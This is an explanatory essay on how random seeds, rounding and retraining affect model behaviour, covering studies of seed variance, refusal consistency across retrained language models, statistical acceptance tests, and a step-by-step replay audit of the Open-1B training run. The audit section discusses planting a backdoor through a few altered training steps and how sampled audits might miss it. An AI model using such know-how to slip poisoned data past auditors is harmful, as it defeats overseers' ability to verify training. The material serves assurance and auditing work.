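Repeating a language model's full pretraining takes far more computation than repeating its fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of small models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including existing runs, there were ten seeds at each of five sizes. The seed set both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

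At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds. Two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, and their training losses had spiked. A developer who trains only one model can't compare it with other runs to see whether it is an outlier.

The similar accuracies concealed different answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the seed-0 model of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

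$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On two tests of school science, kappa was about 0.5 from early in training to the end. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means the models chose the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

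The gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds, as in the BERT experiment, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mostly to benchmarks with too few or badly made test items. Such flaws may also explain some of the spread D'Amour and colleagues measured, but they wouldn't explain why models from the same pretraining run resembled each other.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initial weights. The table shows six of their tests. The last column gives the standard error due to each test's limited number of questions, calculated here from their published confidence intervals.

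| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU in a fill-in format (school and professional subjects) | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
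| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Both measures of spread are averages over checkpoints saved during training. The seed's effect is small, and on most tests smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. This is possible because all ten models answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers all their scores together. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation across seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval, but they compare one standard deviation with nearly two standard errors. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, the variation across seeds is larger on five of the fourteen rows in their table.

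Fine-tuning can be less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model several times with the same data, settings and number of steps. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting values of some added weights. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. The researchers had been treating differences between training recipes as real even when they were smaller than this variation.

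*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared models by the probabilities they assign to the same 10,000 texts. The measure is zero for identical models and grows as the probabilities diverge. It was about 0.1 bits per byte of text between versions of a 410-million-weight model trained with different seeds, and 0.15 to 1.7 between models of different sizes. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits, which developers often do to save memory without expecting a different model, shifted the probabilities by a median of 0.44 in 50 other models.

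By this measure the retrained models are similar. But the texts came from the Pile, which the models were trained on, and Kishino and colleagues did not examine how the results change with other kinds of text. They also left out the two outlier runs, which makes sense for describing normal training but lowers the estimate of how much a retrained model might differ.

### Refusals in 150 language models

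None of these pretraining experiments included a model trained to refuse requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model would refuse the same requests if it were pretrained again. They used models with 1 billion weights because pretraining larger ones repeatedly would have taken too much computing. They report that each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

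The experiment started with 75 pretrained models from a public collection, covering 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering the training text) with three seeds each. Each model then went through the same post-training, the shorter stage that teaches a language model to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Two post-training runs per model, with the examples in a different order, produced 150 models. Each of these answered every test request 20 times, and an automatic classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave a refusal rate for every request.

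For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two lists of rates. It is 1 if the rates rise and fall together across requests. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, and this noise would pull the correlation below 1 even for two identical models, so they corrected for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two lists. Each reliability was estimated by comparing a model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

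| What the two models shared | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 |

A correlation of 0.811 means that one model's refusal rates account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's. Replacing the training text lowered the correlation by only another 0.03. The order in the table held for all 25 recipes. Smaller models, with 150 million and 300 million weights, had slightly larger gaps between a shared run and a new seed. The gap remained when the group used different safety data in post-training and when people instead of the classifier labelled a sample of the answers.

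They also pretrained one of the released models twice more on new GPUs, with its original seed, bitwise-identical initial weights, and the same data order. They did not control the GPUs' arithmetic, so the reruns were not identical. Refusal patterns across the three runs from that seed correlated at 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models pretrained from different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run, so repeating the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

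Even the two reruns on the same kind of GPU had a correlation of only 0.851, so new hardware doesn't explain the result. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original. Their correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither.

With bitwise-reproducible pretraining, each rerun would have ended with the original's weights, and after post-training with a new data order it would have belonged with the models at 0.985. The 0.814 between different seeds would not have changed, because those runs start from different declared configurations. In this experiment, fixing the seed without controlling the arithmetic gave almost none of the benefit of an identical rerun, which fits the one-bit experiments on image networks.

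The reruns all copy a single pretrained model. The confidence intervals show how much the figures might change with other requests, but not with other models. All 150 models come from one family of pretraining runs and variants of one post-training procedure. Larger models might agree more closely with each other.

### Why a lucky seed can be harmless

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives the strongest argument that run-to-run variation matters little. Picard's search had left open whether the best-scoring seed gives a better model or is only lucky on the images used to score it. Jordan trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best network scored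 no better than average.

He then showed that the networks' errors were nearly independent. One picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the errors were independent, about 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. For a test set of $n$ pictures, where a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks get picture $i$ wrong, independence implies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

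This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images is about 20 times smaller than on the test set. A developer could then compare two training methods by running each once.

The same formula shows how much individual predictions vary. The probability that exactly one of two independent networks gets picture $i$ right is $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Adding this up over the test set gives an expected total of about 420 such pictures, but the standard deviation of the total score is only about 15 because most of the differences cancel. For the picture that 36.2% of networks got right, two networks would disagree at least 46% of the time. A hospital administrator who wants to know how many patients the model will get wrong can ignore the seed, but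 the seed could decide the result for a patient with a borderline photograph.

Jordan names two cases in which his finding doesn't hold. One is unstable training, such as fine-tuning the larger version of BERT, where some runs really were better than others. The other is a shift between the training data and the test data. This second exception agrees with the ImageNet and ObjectNet comparison, in which the differences between retrained models' scores looked like chance on ordinary pictures but were real on unusual ones.

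### Models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better elsewhere

Ordinary accuracy can still help predict off-distribution accuracy when the models are very different. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge several 2020 papers which found that larger models trained on more data improve on many stress tests, and that these gains closely track their gains on ordinary tests. Their own two networks fit this pattern, with BiT beating ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary ImageNet, by 26 on ObjectNet and by 36 on pixelated pictures.

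Siblings are harder to rank because their ordinary scores are nearly equal. Among the 50 ResNet-50s, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47). Among the 30 BiTs it was 0.47 (0.13 to 0.71), so their ordinary accuracy gave some indication of which sibling would do better on unusual photographs.

Two retrained copies of BiT, the better network, disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures. That was half as often as two ResNet-50s, but well above BiT's 9% on ordinary pictures of the same objects. On pictures with changed contrast, however, BiT's accuracy varied more than twice as much as ResNet-50's, perhaps because ResNet-50 got only 9% of them right and so had little room to vary. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining possible improvement off-distribution.

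## What an identical rerun shows about other models and unseen inputs

Most teams can't train a hundred models that differ only in seed to see how much they vary. The hospital has one model, trained with seed 17, and a log of reruns that reproduced it exactly. The hospital has to infer how a model trained with seed 18 would behave, or how its own model would behave on untested photographs.

### Ten passes that count once

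Suppose the team's acceptance test requires a model to catch at least 90% of the diseased eyes in a set of labelled photographs from the new camera. The model from seed 17 passes. Let $p$ be the share of all seeds whose models would fail. Apart from the seed 17 result, the team knows nothing about $p$, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has an average of 1/2.

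A randomly chosen seed passes with probability $1-p$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by that probability and rescales the result, which gives the density $2(1-p)$. The average is now

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{one pass}] = \int_0^1 p \cdot 2(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{3}$$

One third is also the chance that seed 18 would give an unacceptable model.

The team now trains with seed 17 ten times in deterministic mode, and the model passes every time. Once the first copy has passed, the other nine are certain to pass whatever $p$ is, so the average of $p$ stays at 1/3. If the team instead spends the same computing time on ten different seeds and all ten models pass, each pass multiplies the density by $1-p$, and the average drops to 1/12.

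| Evidence | Average of $p$ | $p$ is below this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 95% |
| One seed, one run | 1/3 | 78% |
| One seed, ten identical runs | 1/3 | 78% |
| Ten seeds, all pass | 1/12 | 24% |
| A hundred seeds, all pass | 1/102 | 3% |

With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after $k$ failures among $n$ seeds is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs at their largest model size, and two of them, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. A developer who had trained only seeds 0, 1 and 2 would have seen three normal runs and estimated the share of outliers at 1/5. The estimate from all ten runs is 1/4.

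These figures assume that the rest of the pipeline is unchanged, the test never passes an unacceptable model or fails an acceptable one, and nobody picked the seed after seeing results. The last assumption is easy to break. If the team tried thirty seeds and kept the only one that passed, its evidence is 29 failures and one pass, and the average of $p$ is 30/32, or about 94%.

The numbers also depend heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which none of 167 patients has had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. A uniform prior puts the 95% limit on the risk at about 1.8%. A prior based on the older agent, which harmed about 15 patients in 10,000, puts it at 0.11%. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different results. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice,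 puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and for the hospital it gives 1/4 after one pass and 1/22 after ten seeds. It may suit retraining better, since nearly all siblings will pass or fail together if the data determine the behaviour. But under any prior, nine identical reruns leave the estimate from the first run unchanged.

### Reruns that are almost identical

A rerun with the same seed but uncontrolled arithmetic gives a slightly different model, so it carries some information about $p$, though perhaps not much. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. Twenty-five networks trained with different seeds had an average score of 34.74 and a standard deviation of 0.438.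 They then trained 24 networks with every random draw fixed, leaving only the rounding differences between GPUs. The weights drifted apart by about 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047. Using these reruns in place of new seeds would have underestimated the standard deviation by a factor of about nine.

That result can be consistent with the one-bit experiments, in which rounding mattered about as much as a new seed. Those experiments counted disagreements about individual pictures, while FID is one number for a whole set, in which many small differences can cancel.

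Testing one network more thoroughly also doesn't show how much scores vary between retrained networks. Dufour and colleagues generated ten sets of images from each of the 25 networks, and the scores for a single network had a standard deviation of 0.137. Ten times as many sets would measure that network's average score about three times more precisely, but a retrained network's score would still typically differ from the average across networks by about 0.44. Error bars in this field, if reported at all, usually come from resampling a single network.

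### Three thousand clean tests and a different camera

The model from seed 17 will also meet photographs that nobody has tested. Suppose it made no serious errors, such as missing an eye in danger of blindness, on 3,000 test photographs from the training distribution. If its true rate of serious errors is $q$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-q)^{3000}$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

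$$(1-q)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{3000} \approx 0.001$$

The tests support the claim that the error rate is at most about 0.1% for photographs sampled the same way as the test photographs.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens to such a bound when the mix of inputs changes. They studied software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers test it on simulated emergencies (5,000 for the Sizewell B power station in Britain), but some kinds of emergency may be more common in operation than in the tests.

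Sort the inputs into classes, such as camera types. Class $i$ makes up a share $P_i$ of the training distribution and a share $Q_i$ of the photographs in deployment, and the model fails on a fraction $q_i$ of it. If no class is more than $M$ times as common in deployment as in training, then $Q_i \le M P_i$ for every class, and

$$\text{risk}_Q(f) = \sum_i Q_i q_i \;\le\; M\sum_i P_i q_i = M\,\text{risk}_P(f)$$

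The bound on the deployment error rate is therefore $M$ times the bound from the tests. If one type of camera took 2% of the old photographs and takes 20% of those at the new clinic, $M$ is 10 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the clinic uses only that type of camera, $M$ is 50 and the bound is 5%. Once $M$ reaches 1,000, the bound is 100% and excludes no error rate. If the camera took none of the old photographs, no finite $M$ exists, and a model could get every picture from that camera wrong and still pass all 3,000 tests.

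Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes, one of which had only six tests. If that class grows from 0.2% of the inputs to 10.2%, the bound rises by the same factor of 51, from 0.1% to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, so the simple formula is somewhat pessimistic. Adding 300 tests of that class lowers the bound to about 0.22%. Similarly, a few hundred labelled photographs from the hospital's new camera would help far more than thousands more from the old ones.

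The calculation assumes that the test photographs in each class are typical of that class in deployment and that the tests are independent. Photographs of one patient's two eyes would break the second assumption. The calculation also requires a reliable way to recognise a failure. This is easy for a reactor, where every simulated emergency should cause a shutdown, but harder for a retina that two doctors grade differently. The tests can include failures, because the factor $M$ multiplies any upper bound. But for a model with an ordinary error rate of 5%, an $M$ of 10 allows an error rate of 50%.

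A team that knows how common each class will be can improve on this worst case. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends modelling the frequencies expected in operation and reweighting existing test results to match, which gives an estimate of the failure rate as well as a limit. This also requires tests in every class, because a class with no results has nothing to reweight.

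The bound depends on the number of tests, the confidence level and $M$, not on whether training is reproducible. If the hospital retrains its model ten times and runs each copy on the same 3,000 photographs, it gets the same 3,000 answers ten times. If it runs the copies on 27,000 new photographs instead, all 30,000 tests count and the bound falls to 0.01%, because every copy is the same model. The hospital could get the same result by copying the weight file instead of retraining.

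### Reproducing a result and reproducing a finding

Researchers face the same inference problem when they compare training methods. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) describes someone who trains several architectures, ranks them by accuracy, then retrains them and gets a different winner. The usual remedy is to fix the seed, which makes the ranking repeatable, but the ranking may hold only for that seed.

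The paper separates these cases using terms from Goodman and colleagues. A method is reproducible if rerunning the original code gives the same results, which a fixed seed can achieve. A finding is reproducible if a different experiment leads to the same conclusion. A fixed seed can hinder this by hiding variation under which the conclusion should still hold.

To test how often conclusions hold, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten image-classification architectures on six datasets, with ten seeds each. They did this once with settings published for one family of architectures and once with settings tuned for each architecture and dataset, for a total of more than a thousand runs. Most papers train each architecture once. To imitate that, they picked one of the ten seeds at random for each architecture, ranked the architectures, and repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset.

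On easy datasets such as MNIST, the networks' ranking changed a great deal with the random seed, so a conclusion from one seed would often have failed with another. The ranking was more stable on the harder CIFAR-100, and the larger of two VGG networks beat the smaller one on all six datasets. Finding out which rankings would hold required training each network several times. The group kept the training and test samples fixed and studied only image classification, so its experiments don't cover every way a ranking can change.

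Seven years later, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that researchers still often revise their view of which algorithm is best when the experimental settings change. Several recent experiments show how changing the seed can lead to such revisions.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model for images and text on training sets of four sizes. With seed 42, the error score on 1,000 test items fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and one of the steps was statistically significant. With three fresh seeds, the average scores for the four sizes were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one test item. The significance test accounted for variation from the choice of test items, but not from the choice of seed. A deterministic rerun of seed 42 would have reproduced the improvement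 without revealing that it disappeared with other seeds.

In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for spotting faked medical images learned from its own mistakes over 20 rounds. Its best configuration scored 87.0. Two more runs with new seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5, and the three runs averaged 79.3, which was indistinguishable from the score of a system that did no learning. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained language models on those of their own answers that won a majority vote. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. Only the first seed showed a net gain, so a researcher who ran that seed alone would have recommended the method.

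Noisy data can make the outcome even less certain. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning the language model Llama-2 with 40% of the training labels deliberately flipped. One seed led to no loss of accuracy, another to an 11% loss, and a third to complete collapse.

Many findings survive a change of seed. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), all three models trained with the new method beat all three trained with the old one on every measure. If the methods were equally good, the new models would take the top three places by chance once in 20 times. That alone would be moderate evidence, but the gap between methods was also many times larger than the gap between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares fine-tuned siblings in groups of five. In the group with the widest spread, harmfulness scores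 ran from 0.73 to 0.82, so a single run can't establish the exact score, but fine-tuning made every model more harmful than the one it started from.

The same models can also vary more on one measurement than on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied so much across three fine-tuning runs that confirming the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming one half that size about 40. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and their chains of reasoning were about the same length. The data and objective evidently determined the language of the reasoning, but did not determine accuracy to within a few points.

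### If only one model ships

An engineer at the hospital could fairly object that the hospital will deploy one weight file and none of its siblings, so the behavior of that file is what matters. Bouthillier and colleagues partly agree. They call the architecture, together with its standard method of drawing random starting weights, a "model" and each trained set of weights an "instance". They concede that in practice people may care more about the instance, because they use it.

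The objection is right about direct tests. If the hospital runs its frozen model on 300 labelled photographs from the new camera, the result holds for that model, and a bad result from the model trained with seed 18 wouldn't weaken it. The bound from 3,000 clean tests also applies to a single set of weights. Someone who has thoroughly tested the deployed model on the inputs it will receive doesn't need to test models trained with other seeds to justify deploying it.

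Until the frozen model is tested directly on the new camera, its siblings are evidence of how it will perform there. If nobody chose seed 17 with the new camera in mind, its model is a random pick from the siblings with respect to that camera. If 40 of a hundred siblings fail on it, the best estimate of the chance that this one fails is 40%. No team can test everything, and for untested behaviour the siblings are often the best evidence available.

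Claims about the training process also need evidence from models trained with other seeds. A company that tells the hospital "our pipeline produces models that work on any camera" is making a claim about every seed. A single good model is weak evidence for that claim, about as weak as one pass is for a low value of $p$.

The hospital will also retrain, perhaps with another year of photographs or corrected labels. The changed data will produce a new model even if the seed is still 17 and the arithmetic is still deterministic. If each retraining is a fresh pick with the same $p$, the chance that the next five yearly models are all acceptable is 2/7, or about 29%, after a single pass. Identical reruns would leave it at 29%, but passes from ten different seeds would raise it to 11/16, or about 69%. New data could change $p$ as well, so these figures are only a rough guide to the risk that an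 untested process will produce an unacceptable model.

Siblings also help a team decide what to test. The hospital could run twenty siblings on 10,000 unlabelled photographs from the new camera without involving doctors, then ask doctors to label the few hundred on which the models disagree most. The training data did not determine the answer for those photographs, and on each one some of the siblings, possibly including the frozen model, must be wrong. These photographs alone would give a distorted estimate of the overall error rate, so the doctors should also label a random sample, which will catch some of the mistakes that all twenty models make.

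### When every sibling agrees

Sibling models can also share a defect, such as relying on a mark that doctors drew on the old photographs of diseased eyes. All hundred BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained got the same 526 examples wrong, about a third of the errors a typical copy made. A vote among the copies would have got those examples wrong too. The fine-tuned models in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* similarly agreed on which items were hard, whatever the size of their training set.

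The calculation of $p$ deals with this only by assuming that the test is reliable. If the test photographs also carry the mark, every sibling passes even though none is acceptable. Ten passes from ten seeds are then no better evidence of an acceptable model than ten identical reruns.

A long run of passes can be a reason to suspect the test. Suppose the team gives a 10% chance to the possibility that every sibling relies on the mark and the test can't detect it, and otherwise keeps the uniform prior and assumes the test is reliable. Ten passes are certain in the first case and have a probability of only 1/11 in the second, so Bayes' rule raises the 10% to 55%. The expected share of unacceptable models is then about 59%, compared with 45% after a single pass. Much of that jump comes from the uniform prior, which makes ten passes in a row unlikely for a working test. A team with good reason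 to expect its models to pass would become suspicious more slowly.

Training with more seeds won't show whether the acceptance test can distinguish a model that detects the disease from one that detects the mark, but testing a deliberately bad model might. The hospital can train one on photographs in which the mark is the only clue to the disease. If that model passes too, the test can't make that distinction, and the team needs unmarked photographs before any number of passes is good evidence that a model detects the disease.

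## What fixed seeds and hardware contribute to safety assurance

Safety assurance means collecting evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Identical reruns add little to the evidence about how a model behaves. They are useful for the rest of the evidence, which concerns the model's history: which version the team tested, what went into it, and whether anything went wrong during training.

### Which model did the team test?

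The team can show that the clinic is running the model they tested by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the tested and deployed weight files. This requires no retraining, so it works equally well for a model whose training can't be reproduced.

Reproducible training lets an auditor trace a model's weights back to the data and code that produced them. Without it, a gap in the record can be hard to fill later. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about driving scenes, describes such a gap in an appendix. The researchers had to recover a training file and compute its hash during an audit, because nobody had recorded one at training time and the original data identifier was blank. The file's answer labels (3,440 As, 2,980 Bs, 2,870 Cs and 3,007 Ds) match the training log. That is decent evidence, but a file with a few reworded questions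 would have the same counts. With bitwise-reproducible training, the researchers could have retrained from the recovered file and compared the weights. A match would have confirmed that the file was the one used, though recording the hash at training time would have taken much less work.

### Tracing faults

A repeatable run also makes faults easier to trace, because a failure comes back every time. During development of Open-1B, the gradient in the first block of the network grew to more than 1,000 after about 2,000 steps, while the other blocks trained normally. Donaghy and colleagues replaced, one at a time, the attention kernel, the attention pattern, the order of additions, the data sampler and the learning rate, but the problem remained. Replacing the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones removed it, which pointed to the way the software rounded weights to 8 bits.

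This method works best on large effects. Each replacement also changes the rounding, so the run that follows would produce a different model even if the replacement had no other effect. If a gradient falls from 1,000 to its usual size, the replacement clearly caused the drop. An accuracy gain of 0.2 points may come from the rounding instead, since changing one bit of one weight can shift accuracy by that much.

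Exact repetition can expose hardware errors. A chip that occasionally flips a bit will rarely flip the same one twice, so a repeated step that gives a different hash is a warning. Open-1B's run stopped several times, and after each restart from a checkpoint the engineers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the stop. A chip that makes the same mistake every time would pass this comparison. Repeating the step on a different chip would catch it, but only if the software gives the same bits on both.

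Rerunning the training and comparing hashes does not catch a mistake in the code, because an identical rerun repeats the mistake and every hash matches. For example, an early version of Open-1B's 8-bit attention code produced gradients of exactly zero for one group of weights. The engineers noticed because the overall gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens.

### How an outsider audits Open-1B

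Gensyn published Open-1B's training data and code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that outsiders could check the training, including individual steps.

1. The auditor picks a step and loads the last checkpoint before it, which contains the weights and the optimiser's running averages. For step 5,037, that would mean starting from step 5,000 and replaying the steps in between.
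2. The audit program takes the place of each of the cluster's 48 GPUs in turn. For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches of four text windows per step, so the program works through 288 small batches.
3. It adds the gradients in the same fixed order as the cluster. Across the six machines, that order is:

$$\big((g_0 \oplus g_1) \oplus (g_2 \oplus g_3)\big) \oplus (g_4 \oplus g_5)$$

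4. It updates the weights, computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

The program doesn't need to store all six machines' gradients at once. It merges two partial sums as soon as they cover the same number of machines, like carrying digits when counting in binary. With eight machines, it would hold at most four partial sums instead of eight.

Auditors can divide the work of replaying the run. Each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, so if auditors together confirm the starting weights and every step after them, the final weights must follow from the declared data and code. The 48 GPUs took a median of 28 seconds per step for most of the run, so one GPU of the same kind would need roughly 20 minutes per step and about three years for all 80,957 steps. A thousand volunteers with such GPUs could finish in a little over a day, though most people's computers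 are slower.

Partial coverage gives weaker assurance. Suppose a developer secretly used undisclosed text in $k$ steps, and auditors check a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of all steps. The chance that they catch at least one altered step is about

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered step, auditors would have to check about 26% of the run if the developer altered ten steps, and 95% if the developer altered only one. Small alterations are a realistic concern because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A single step covers about 4.7 million tokens, or some 3,500 average-length documents, although text seen in only one step might not have a lasting effect.

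The auditor also has to trust the arithmetic library, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. The audit repeats the developer's calculation with the developer's kernels, so a fault in them could affect both calculations equally.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same idea to outsourced fine-tuning, in which a customer pays another company to adapt a language model. That company seals a record of the run, and an auditor replays selected steps. All 2,100 steps in the evaluation replayed bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and 15,000 checks of honest records raised no false alarms. In a separate 20-step test, a simulated cheat made up the update at step 7 without computing any gradient. The auditor had a preset list of steps that included step 7, so the test doesn't measure how often random selection would find the fabrication.

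### Can an auditor know "which biases may be present"?

Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but they claim that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

If auditors have checked every training step, they can be sure that no text outside the published dataset influenced the weights. That rules out any bias that only secret data could have caused. The developer of an ordinary open model cannot offer this assurance. Auditors can also search the published data when they suspect a particular bias.

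An auditor can't work out a model's biases just from the 400 billion tokens of text it was trained on, because the data alone don't determine what a network learns. BERT models trained on the same data, for example, differed widely in how well they handled sentences with subject and object swapped, and in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. Gensyn trained Open-1B with seed 42. With seed 43, the model would have different hashes and might have different biases, but it would pass the same audit. The auditor would also have the same dataset to guess its biases from.

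The claim also fails for harmful text in the declared data. Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering that its four public sources had done. If someone planted poisoned pages on the web before those sources collected them, the pages could be in the published dataset, and the audit would correctly confirm that Gensyn trained on them.

The audit also does not reveal runs that a developer chose not to publish. A developer could train twenty models with different seeds, keep the one with the slant it preferred, and publish a record in which every step replays correctly. This would have taken a lot of compute for Open-1B, which occupied 48 GPUs for a month, but it would take little for a small classifier like the hospital's.

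Finding a model's biases requires testing it. Donaghy and colleagues write that when a model's training data is secret, some preferences are hard or impossible to detect until someone examines the particular subject. The same is true of Open-1B, although its data is published. An audit also shows that any bias such a test finds arose from the published data, code and seed.

### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

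Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on these questions. Engineers have long developed aircraft software under standards such as DO-178, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that these standards are insufficient for AI because its developers start from data, not written requirements. A report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, quoted in Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021), distinguishes training from compiling code because "the whole training process influences the output".

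Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets out what the agency expects of machine-learning applications that assist people or work in a team with them. It lists numbered objectives for the company seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them, but EASA doesn't present it as definitive guidance. In November 2025 the agency followed it with a formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

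The table sorts the concept paper's main objectives on training by what they concern.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What it concerns | Does an identical rerun help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-07 (traceability) | Trace the datasets to their sources and show that each processing operation is reproducible | Repeatability | Yes |
| CM-01 | Put the datasets and data tools under configuration control, including version records, change control and reproducibility | Repeatability | Yes |
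| LM-02, LM-03 | Specify the training hardware, software, settings and method of choosing initial weights, and qualify the training environment | Repeatability | Partly, by confirming that the record is complete |
| LM-07-SL | Show that training is reproducible, with estimates of how much the results vary | Variation between models | Very little |
| LM-11 | Analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when the data, initial weights or settings change | Sensitivity to seeds and data | No |
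| LM-09, LM-10 | Measure performance on test data and check the model against its requirements | Behaviour | No |
| LM-12, LM-13 | Test the model with noisy inputs, in adverse conditions and on off-distribution and adversarial inputs | Behaviour | No |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Give a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development, and verify it | Behaviour | No |

EASA suggests a statistical method for LM-07-SL. The applicant chooses a type of model that is flexible enough to fit the data but not so flexible that its results vary widely, and estimates the variation by, for example, training on resampled data. An applicant who saw only the word "reproducibility" in LM-07-SL might misread it and submit two matching weight files. A pipeline with a fixed seed could produce matching files every time and still give widely varying results when the training data is resampled.

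Of EASA's objectives, LM-11 is the most relevant to seeds. EASA names random initialisation as a possible source of instability, alongside replaced data points, labelling errors and different settings, and says that managing such effects supports the case that the learning process is repeatable. Fixing the seed to manage the effect of initialisation would hide the variation without measuring it. LM-11 calls for an analysis of stability, so a team needs to train models from several seeds.

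The limits in LM-04 can in principle cover every sibling at once. One formula that EASA gives bounds the gap between training error and error in operation, with probability $1-\delta$, for every model of a given type:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

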